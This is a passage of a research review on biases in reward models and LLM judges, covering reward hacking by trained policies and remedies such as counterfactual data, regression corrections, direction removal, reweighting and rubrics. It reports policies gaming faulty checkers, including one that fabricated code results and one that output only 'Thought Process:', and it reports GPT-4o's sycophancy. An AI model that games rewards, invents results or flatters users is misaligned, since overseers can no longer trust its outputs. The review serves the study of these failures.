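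Verhoeven and colleagues point out that these associations don't prove what causes a reward model's scores. They mainly tested a 1-billion-parameter model, though a larger one from the same family led to the same conclusions. The study also had no pairs that differed only in length, so it can't distinguish raters who like length from raters who like the content of long answers.

### Does the preference come from pretraining?

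Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Some of the reward model's preferences could come from this earlier stage, called pretraining.

Pretraining seems to explain why Llama-based reward models favour words about achievement and Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models, before any training on preferences. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer their questions with each of 82 nouns about achievement or relationships. For the positive questions, achievement words ranked higher in Llama and relationship words ranked higher in Gemma.

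They also compared later versions of these models, trained to follow instructions, in 21 combinations of different sizes. In every combination, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew as the models got larger. When the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, they found the difference between the two families "surprisingly durable".

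Pretraining teaches a model to predict which words are likely, which may also be why reward models tend to favour common words. But favouring words like "love" or "freedom" is different from penalising hedges or long answers.

The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough check on whether pretraining is the main cause of errors involving hedges and length. Two were 8-billion-parameter models from Skywork, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. A third, from AllenAI, was also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. If pretraining were the main cause, the two Llama-based models should behave most alike.

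Among the three models compared, changing the developer made more difference than changing the base model. On factual questions with believable wrong answers, AllenAI's Llama model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was hedged, while both Skywork models usually didn't. AllenAI's model also lost much more accuracy than either Skywork model when correct mathematics solutions became longer. However, on one of the four question sets used to test hedges, changing the base model made more difference. Three models are too few to settle which matters more, and the developers may have differed in more than their preference data.

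### Do judges fail to understand what they read?

A judge can't ignore a hedge or a boast unless it can tell it apart from the substance of an answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this ability inside the judges.

In one study, researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that shouldn't affect quality, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful or a claim that someone had carefully revised it. Seven LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. Favourable cues made little difference overall.

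The effects varied a lot between cues. For Llama-3.1-8B, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, while a more negative tone lowered them by only 0.07. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered scores, by about 0.46 points.

To find what changed inside a judge, the researchers used its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads a text. They worked in three main steps:

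1. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, once with the original answer and once with the cue added.
2. They subtracted the first set of numbers from the second, keeping only pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score.
3. They combined these differences into a typical one for each cue. This gave a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations.

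They then altered the activations directly for three of the unfavourable cues. Adding the direction while the judge read an unaltered answer lowered the score as if the cue were there. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue returned the score nearly to its original level. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

This suggests that the judge had enough information to score the answer fairly, but the cue biased its score. Similarly, Fein and colleagues found that reward models recovered much of their accuracy after signals related to hedging or length were removed. A lack of ability therefore doesn't explain these errors well.

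The directions may not represent only the cues, though. Using the direction for a different cue had about half the effect of using the right one, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random change. The directions therefore have something in common, perhaps a general tendency to lower the score. That wouldn't be surprising, since Xu and colleagues selected pairs in which the score moved. Some cues arguably should also affect the judgment. A person who heard that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful might reasonably look at it more critically.

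The experiment didn't cover negation or sarcasm, where a model's ability probably matters more. A small model such as GPT-5 Nano, which misses most sarcasm even when asked to look for it, is unlikely to account for it when grading. Recent models are less likely to lack the ability to handle simple negation, since even the small Qwen3-8B could compare affirmative and negated statements almost perfectly.

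### What changes when a policy learns from the score?

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy, a version of GPT-2, to continue passages from books, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They trained the classifier on Amazon product reviews, and the reward was its estimate of the log odds that a text was positive. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from ordinary language. Without it, the policy produced nonsense, including a continuation that began "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

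The researchers also trained a policy on 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a rater saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most "positive and happy" one. People preferred the new policy's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases, and to those of the policy trained with the sentiment classifier in 77%. A classifier that works on product reviews may be a poor measure of how happy a story is.

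During one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text that raters would like least. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also changed the penalty for drift in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

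A sentiment program with a reversed sign would have swapped the labels for good and bad reviews, and anyone could have corrected this by swapping them back. The policy trained on a reward with a reversed sign instead learned to produce the lowest-rated kind of text every time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A policy can exploit a reward even when the code has no errors. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

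The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the problem came from focusing too much on short-term feedback.

A modest change in the balance between rewards can have this effect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal subtracts 0.5 for flattery and user ratings add 1. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, so flattery now increases the policy's reward even though neither signal has changed.

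Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode supports the idea that people's ratings contain the error, since the users who tried the model liked it. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and has not published an experiment showing how much the user ratings contributed.

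### Can training tolerate wrong rewards?

Some research suggests that errors in the reward matter less than these examples imply. The main example is a September 2026 study by Plesner and colleagues, in which cheap graders trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions almost as well as expensive ones. Policies trained with one cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 0.01 below the best result, out of a maximum of 1. They gained 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader, and grading cost about 99% less than with the expensive reference models.

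Random errors are fairly easy to tolerate, for a reason that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in a review of 58 studies. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it wrongly accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of correct ones, then

average reward for a correct answer − average reward for a wrong answer = (1 − *b*) − *a*

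If a reward model misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, the difference in their average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Correct answers still receive more on average, so the policy can learn from the rewards, but more slowly. At 50% the difference is zero and the policy can't learn from them. In one experiment in the review, a policy whose rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% for one with accurate rewards. But another policy collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30%.

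The errors described in this report are systematic because they depend on features of the answer, such as a hedge or a cheerful opening. A policy can learn to add or remove these features, so the error rate changes during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took a perfectly accurate checker and introduced errors into it. In some runs, it accepted any answer that contained a particular word, a mistake that even a simple lexicon could make. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results for two of these words:

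| What the checker accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 85.6% |
| Also any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The policies changed their usual answers in other ways besides inserting the word. One learned to begin with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the problem properly. Another learned to write computer code, which it couldn't run, and make up the result.

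Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often a phrase appeared before training and on whether the answers containing it tended to be correct. To measure the second factor, they computed each answer's advantage, which is its true reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Common phrases that mostly appeared in wrong answers led to collapse, while those that mostly appeared in right answers tended to stop progress early.

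A checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct number stopped the policy's progress early. One that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to worse results.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm to accuracy. When the checker rejected everything in English, one policy switched to Chinese and kept improving. A scorer that rejects correct answers for hedging makes the same kind of error. The policy might then stop hedging and end up just as accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would notice little more than a delay and wouldn't see that the hedges were gone.

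Policies have exploited real scorers as well as deliberately faulty ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an LLM judge tended to accept phrases commonly used to introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's answers were just "Thought Process:". In another study, researchers trained a policy against a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they reworded the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of what it had learned was apparently how to phrase things.

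Plesner and colleagues used real language models as graders, so the grading errors were probably partly systematic. Their study is evidence that training can work even when these errors aren't purely random. It also shows that a grader's overall agreement with a reference doesn't guarantee that training with it will succeed. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well. One of the best policies was trained with Gemma's grades, while a policy trained with Qwen3 8B's grades ended up worse than before training.

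Plesner and colleagues didn't specifically test whether policies could exploit their graders' biases. The finished policies were scored by three other language models, which may share those biases. If these models and the graders all overrate confident wording, a policy that has only learned to sound confident will appear to have improved.

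## Which older remedies work on judges and reward models?

Researchers who found a fault in an older text classifier could train it on better examples, correct its scores afterwards, remove the unwanted feature from its internal representation, or split its verdict into parts. All four remedies now have versions for judges or reward models, and most reduce the bias they target, though several also lower accuracy elsewhere. Researchers have tested them mainly on length and formatting, less on hedges, and hardly at all on tone or sarcasm.

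### Training on edited examples

A film-review classifier that counts the word "script" against a film needs examples showing that the word doesn't matter. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. An edited review keeps most of its words, including "script", but has the opposite label. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while those trained on both did well on both.

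Bharadwaj and colleagues adapted this method to the reward models that favoured jargon and vagueness. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the models further to prefer the chosen answer over the rewritten one, mixing in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

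On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The design of the new pairs helps explain the two increases. The added feature appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize lists rather than ignore them. The edited film reviews avoid this problem because the irrelevant words appear under both labels. The reward models' preference for lists also already matched people's, so there was little to correct.

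A more neutral approach is to pair two equally good answers that differ only in the feature and label them a tie. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof that, in a simple mathematical model of preference training, such ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones.

For negation, the closest equivalent is the method in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025). Rezaei and Blanco took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and reversed the meaning of the second by adding or removing a "not". The model had to learn to distinguish the original second sentence from the reversed one. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" might be followed by "It didn't display any images" or "It displayed some images". Half of the original second sentences contained a negation,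 so the model couldn't succeed just by checking for "not". Training on both kinds of reversal worked better than training on either alone.

Rezaei and Blanco tested the models on CondaQA, which asks the same question about a passage and three edited versions of it, some with a different meaning. The share of questions answered correctly for all four passages rose from 2.4% to 17.6% for the smaller version of RoBERTa and from 29.6% to 34.0% for the larger one. The stronger model gained less, and today's judges are far stronger than either, so they may gain little. They didn't test any judges or reward models.

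Rezaei and Blanco also found that language models can be unreliable at producing such pairs. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to add or remove a negation and change nothing else, but the models kept making further changes that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training for truthfulness made the models avoid false statements. They used grammatical rules instead, which reversed the meaning correctly in 96 of the 100 sentences they checked.

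### Adjusting for length with a regression

Dividing a lexicon's total by the number of words assumes that length has a fixed effect on the score. A regression estimates the effect from data. For votes between two chatbots, one can add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA − qB + g·d)))

Here qA and qB are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is how much longer A's answer is, and g is the estimated effect of length. Suppose A's answers are one unit longer than B's, g is 0.5, and A wins 55% of the votes. A 55% win rate means qA − qB + g × d is 0.2, so qA − qB is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If the answers were equally long, A would win only 43% of the votes.

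Arena's style control, the adjustment behind the rankings mentioned earlier, works this way and adds terms for features such as headings and lists. Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to an LLM judge that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, sets the length difference to zero, and reports the win rate the regression then predicts.

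Controlling for length can change which model appears better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from a small reward model called GRM, with and without a penalty for length. The model trained without the penalty won 47.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the model trained with it wrote answers 28% shorter and won 40.2%. After length control, their win rates were 37.5% and 44.5%, respectively.

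A regression can separate length from quality only if each chatbot's answers vary in length. If each chatbot's answers were always the same length, but some chatbots wrote more than others, we couldn't tell from the votes whether the wordier ones won because of their length or because they were better. Because the regression only counts words, it also removes credit for length that comes from useful content.

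Developers can correct a reward model's scores in a similar way. Shinoda and colleagues tested two corrections. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, so an answer 500 characters longer loses another 0.5. The other estimates how rewards change with length across many answers and subtracts that estimated effect.

RM-Bench contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on Easy items, the incorrect answer has it on Hard items, and both have the same style on Normal items. A reward model that was unaffected by style should therefore be about equally accurate on all three types of item.

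| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

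The regression corrected GRM's preference for richer style almost exactly, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which then did 20 points better when the wrong answer had the richer style than when the correct one did. Overall accuracy didn't change, so an average score would not have shown the reversal.

The same correction looked much better on RewardBench, where it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose by eight points on pairs where the better answer was shorter and fell by less than two points on pairs where the better answer was longer.

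### Removing a direction from the model's internal representation

Another older remedy removes an unwanted feature from a model's internal representations. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier to detect the feature, then removed the direction that the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no such classifier could find the feature. The systems they treated included a tweet classifier.

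Fein and colleagues used a simpler version to reduce the penalties for hedging and length described earlier. To find the direction for hedging, they averaged a reward model's last-layer activations for hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. They then corrected the activations for each new answer with this formula:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here h is the list of activations, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and p·h measures how far h extends along p. The constant α sets the fraction of that component to remove. Suppose a hedge adds 2 units along p and each unit lowers the reward by 0.5. Without correction, the hedge lowers the reward by 1 point. With α at 0.5 it lowers the reward by half a point, and with α at 1 it doesn't lower it at all. To correct several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first adjusted the directions so that they didn't overlap.

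The method also worked on data other than the mathematics problems used to find the length direction. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, the old model that favoured long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised long answers, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected when a penalty is removed.

They also tested the correction on choosing the best of 64 answers to the same question. With a direction taken from similar prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The method did better here than the regression correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell almost to zero, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

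Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with all the corrections combined. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the public ranking.

Removing a whole direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues applied the method to the confidence-label test described earlier. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because that model's preference for confidence was already partly justified. Removing half left it at 0.35. A developer therefore needs labelled test data to choose α, and a value that works for one model can harm another.

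The method reduced the influence of answer order in three of the five models, but it failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred the answer that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. The models' representations of agreement with the user and correctness apparently overlap.

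Fein and colleagues also list a preference for particular language models' writing styles among the biases that a single direction can't fix. The preference was weak on average, but in some cases the correlation between reward and similarity to one model's style reached 0.2 to 0.4.

### Replacing the activations of selected neurons

Shinoda and colleagues intervened on individual neurons instead of a direction. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scored an answer, they replaced each selected neuron's activity with its median over 500 RewardBench examples. They did this to estimate what the rewards would be if the answers didn't differ in these features.

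In one example, FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. The false one was long and heavily formatted, began with "Sure!" and included a made-up "autumn hormone". It scored −3.0312, just above the short, correct explanation at −3.0468. After the intervention, the correct explanation scored higher, at −3.0625 against −3.1250.

The effect across RM-Bench was small. GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on Hard items and fell by half a point on Easy ones. FsfairX's fell slightly on Hard items. The method avoids the losses that length corrections cause on Easy items, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but mostly because it changes so little. Both models remained at least 38 points more accurate on Easy items than on Hard ones. The intervention affected 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

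The policies benefited more than one would expect from these figures. When GRM supplied the preferences for training Llama 3 8B, the intervention raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% and its length-controlled rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. With Gemma 2 9B as the policy, the length-controlled rate rose by less than half a percentage point and the plain rate fell slightly. A language model judged all these comparisons, so a bias it shared with the reward model could have affected the results.

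Exclamation marks are the only feature here related to cheerfulness. On pairs in which the worse answer had more exclamation marks, the intervention did not change GRM's accuracy and raised FsfairX's by one point.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues left the training examples unchanged but gave them different weights. They first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B in the usual way on 74,508 preference pairs. Next they made many small random changes to the trained model and recorded how each version performed on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If versions that do well on a particular training pair also tend to do well on Hard items, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard items. They calculated the weight of each pair as

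weight = 1 + αs

where s measures how far the pair moves the model in the desired direction and α sets the strength of the change. The desired direction was worse performance on Easy items and better performance on Normal and Hard ones. They then trained a new model with these weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

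They also tried a more detailed version with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one set of goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
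| Reweighted, separate goals by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With one set of goals, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard items and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a model that ignores style no longer benefits when the style happens to favour the correct answer. Compared with its accuracy on Normal items, the model has lost most of that benefit on Easy items, where it now scores only 4.5 points higher, but it still scores 12.5 points lower on Hard items.

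The effect varied widely between subjects. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard chat questions but barely changed on Hard code questions. The worst side effect was on harmless questions that look alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy version of these, where a detailed answer is compared with a plainer refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, mainly because the preferred answer was much longer. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard items. An advantage of working on the training data is that a person can read the example behind each weight.

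The weights also worked for other models without recalculation. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. Reusing the weights avoids repeating a calculation that took about 2,000 hours on advanced AI chips.

These gains may be smaller on new data, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

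More and better data can help much more. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs to train it. The model was 97.0% accurate on RM-Bench's Easy items and 86.5% accurate on its Hard ones. But the same model often scored wrong mathematics answers above correct ones when the correct ones were hedged or long, so a good RM-Bench score doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased by wording.

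### Splitting the verdict into parts

If a reviewer finds a film's costumes excellent, its music good and its script atrocious, a single score can't show which parts the reviewer liked. Aspect-based sentiment analysis scores each part separately. Rubrics do the same for answers, so a judge can give credit for a cheerful tone under one criterion without also raising the grade for accuracy. This works only if the judge assesses each criterion correctly.

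*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 language models as judges on 2,458 criteria with human labels. The judges checked long research reports and even longer records of AI agents writing software. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on those it didn't, so a judge that passed everything would score 50%.

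The best judge for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. For the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. Weaker judges did much worse, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 51.6% on research reports, hardly better than guessing.

Even a small error rate adds up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right about 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will grade every criterion of a ten-item rubric correctly for only about 35% of answers. The total score will often still be close, since one mistake among ten equally weighted criteria changes it by only a tenth. A mistake on an essential criterion matters more.

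Judges were generally better at checking presentation than substance. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on criteria about format and 86.4% on those about logic. In training, scores for format would therefore be more reliable than scores for reasoning. This could be one reason the policy trained with *Autorubric* improved most on style, although that study involved different models and tasks.

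Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, a user asks a coding assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant refuses but mentions a hidden instruction. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its instructions, and the judge passed it for refusing to reveal the key. The judge had credited good behaviour on one point to another, an error that separate criteria are supposed to prevent.

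Checking several criteria in one request saves money but can undo the benefit of separating them. On coding records, all six judges tested this way became less accurate when a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small, with both gains and losses in accuracy. If a rubric is meant to keep one quality from influencing the grade for another, checking one criterion per request is safer.

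Stricter instructions had mixed effects. On coding records, asking for explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict helped, but three to five votes gave most of the benefit, since repetition can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. Combining judges from different developers might help more, because different judges often make different mistakes. Among three leading models, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records.

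These criteria were also easier to judge than many used in practice, because the researchers had removed ambiguous ones. The researchers didn't vary tone, hedging or length while holding content fixed, so the study doesn't show how much rubrics reduce bias from those features.

### Changing how the judge compares answers

The easiest remedies to apply change only the judge's prompt or procedure. Soumik compared four of them on the five judges whose preference for padded answers was discussed earlier. The first was a prompt to score five general qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, before choosing an answer. The second was a prompt to reason step by step. The third showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The fourth combined the other three.

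Soumik measured agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows averages across the five judges, and the ranges show the changes for individual judges in percentage points.

| Procedure | MT-Bench average | Change by judge | LLMBar average | Change by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
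| Plain prompt | 63.5% | | 75.5% | |
| Score five qualities | 64.5% | −1.0 to +2.2 | 74.1% | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step | 65.7% | +0.2 to +7.2 | 80.1% | 0 to +13.0 |
| Run both orders | 65.6% | +0.7 to +4.7 | 69.4% | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Combine all three | 68.2% | −0.5 to +11.5 | 70.9% | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only procedure that didn't lower any judge's score on either test. On MT-Bench, the combined procedure produced the two largest gains, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also made Flash the most accurate judge in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. But on LLMBar, the combined procedure lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

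Running both orders lowered scores on LLMBar because a tie is never the right answer there. If a judge always picks the first answer in a certain pair, it is right half the time by luck when only one order is run. Running both orders produces conflicting verdicts, which count as a tie and are always wrong. On MT-Bench, where people called about a quarter of the pairs ties, some of these recorded ties were correct. The procedure replaced lucky guesses with ties that show the judge had no stable preference, so the lower LLMBar score doesn't mean the judges became more biased. Knowing that a judge has no stable preference is useful unless the developer needs a winner every time.

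Better agreement with people doesn't mean less bias either. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and scored their preference for Markdown from −1 to +1. With the plain prompt, Claude scored +0.68 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.76. Step-by-step reasoning lowered these scores to +0.49 and +0.60, although it had increased GPT-4o's preference for padded answers. The combined procedure greatly improved Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench, but it slightly raised Claude's preference for Markdown, to +0.73.

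Four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Some of that preference may be fair, because formatting can make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time on average. Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but didn't test either. An instruction to ignore tone could also be tried, since Lukassen and colleagues' prompts didn't include one.

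## How can one tell that a remedy has worked?

By 2019 the best sentiment classifiers could tell positive sentences from negative ones with more than 90% accuracy. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) argues that saturated benchmarks made the field look more mature than it was. Average scores can mislead in the same way when used to test remedies for judges and reward models, because a remedy can raise the average while the failure it was meant to fix remains or a new one replaces it.

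### What did average accuracy hide?

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) ran four classifiers on six collections of sentences and kept the sentences that all four got wrong. After they removed those with faulty labels, 836 remained. Of these, 97 contained negation, 58 contained sarcasm or irony, and 38 contained a modal construction such as "I thought it could have been more".

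They also found that the negation had no bearing on the sentiment in 80% of the negated sentences that the classifiers got right, but in only 25% of those they got wrong. The classifiers had apparently learned to ignore most negations, which leads to errors when a negation does affect the sentiment.

As a remedy, the researchers then trained the language model BERT on the labelled phrases that Socher and colleagues had collected, instead of only on whole sentences. Accuracy on the ordinary test, which had five possible labels, rose from 53.0% to 55.1%. On the difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% for negation, but fell from 20.8% to 18.8% for irony and from 33.3% to 24.4% for words such as "miss" and "reject" that shift a sentence's polarity.

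The two losses amount to a few sentences and could be chance. The gain is also inflated, because the untreated BERT was one of the four classifiers whose errors defined the collection. It had to score zero on sentences from the same source as its training data, so almost any other model would have looked better. Anyone who collects a judge's mistakes, applies a remedy and tests it on those same mistakes will have the same problem.

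### Contrast sets

A fairer way to find hidden failures is to edit ordinary test items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to change each item slightly, usually so that the right answer changed too. In one film review, "copious" gags in a film that failed became "hilarious" gags in a film that succeeded. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. The experts worked without consulting a model, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks.

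BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original film reviews and 84.2% on versions edited to reverse their sentiment, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews weren't harder to understand. BERT made a mistake in 22.2% of pairs, almost exactly the sum of its two error rates (6.2% and 15.8%), so it hardly ever got both versions wrong. It must therefore have given a review and its reversal the same verdict about a fifth of the time.

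Contrast sets resemble CheckList's directional tests, but the model must also get every example in the set right. They suit judges well because a judge that rejects every hedged answer will do fine on wrong hedged answers, and only a set that also includes a correct hedged answer reveals this bias.

Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model has failed but can't show that it has succeeded, because nobody can write every possible edit.

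### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

A lexicon program is perfectly reliable, in the sense that it gives the same text the same score every time. It may still not be valid, meaning that the score may not measure what it is supposed to measure. *Peer Reviewing Revisited* (2019) compared 18 lexicon-based tools with peer reviewers' own labels for their comments. It points out that sentiment tools pick up how something is expressed, while the labels recorded whether the point itself was favourable. For example, "I would gently suggest that the proof is wrong" is politely worded but makes a very unfavourable point.

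Norman and colleagues found the same split among LLM judges. They measured the reliability of 16 judges by repeating each comparison three to five times. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, where 1 is perfect, yet answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and one position won about 62% of the time. High reliability therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable.

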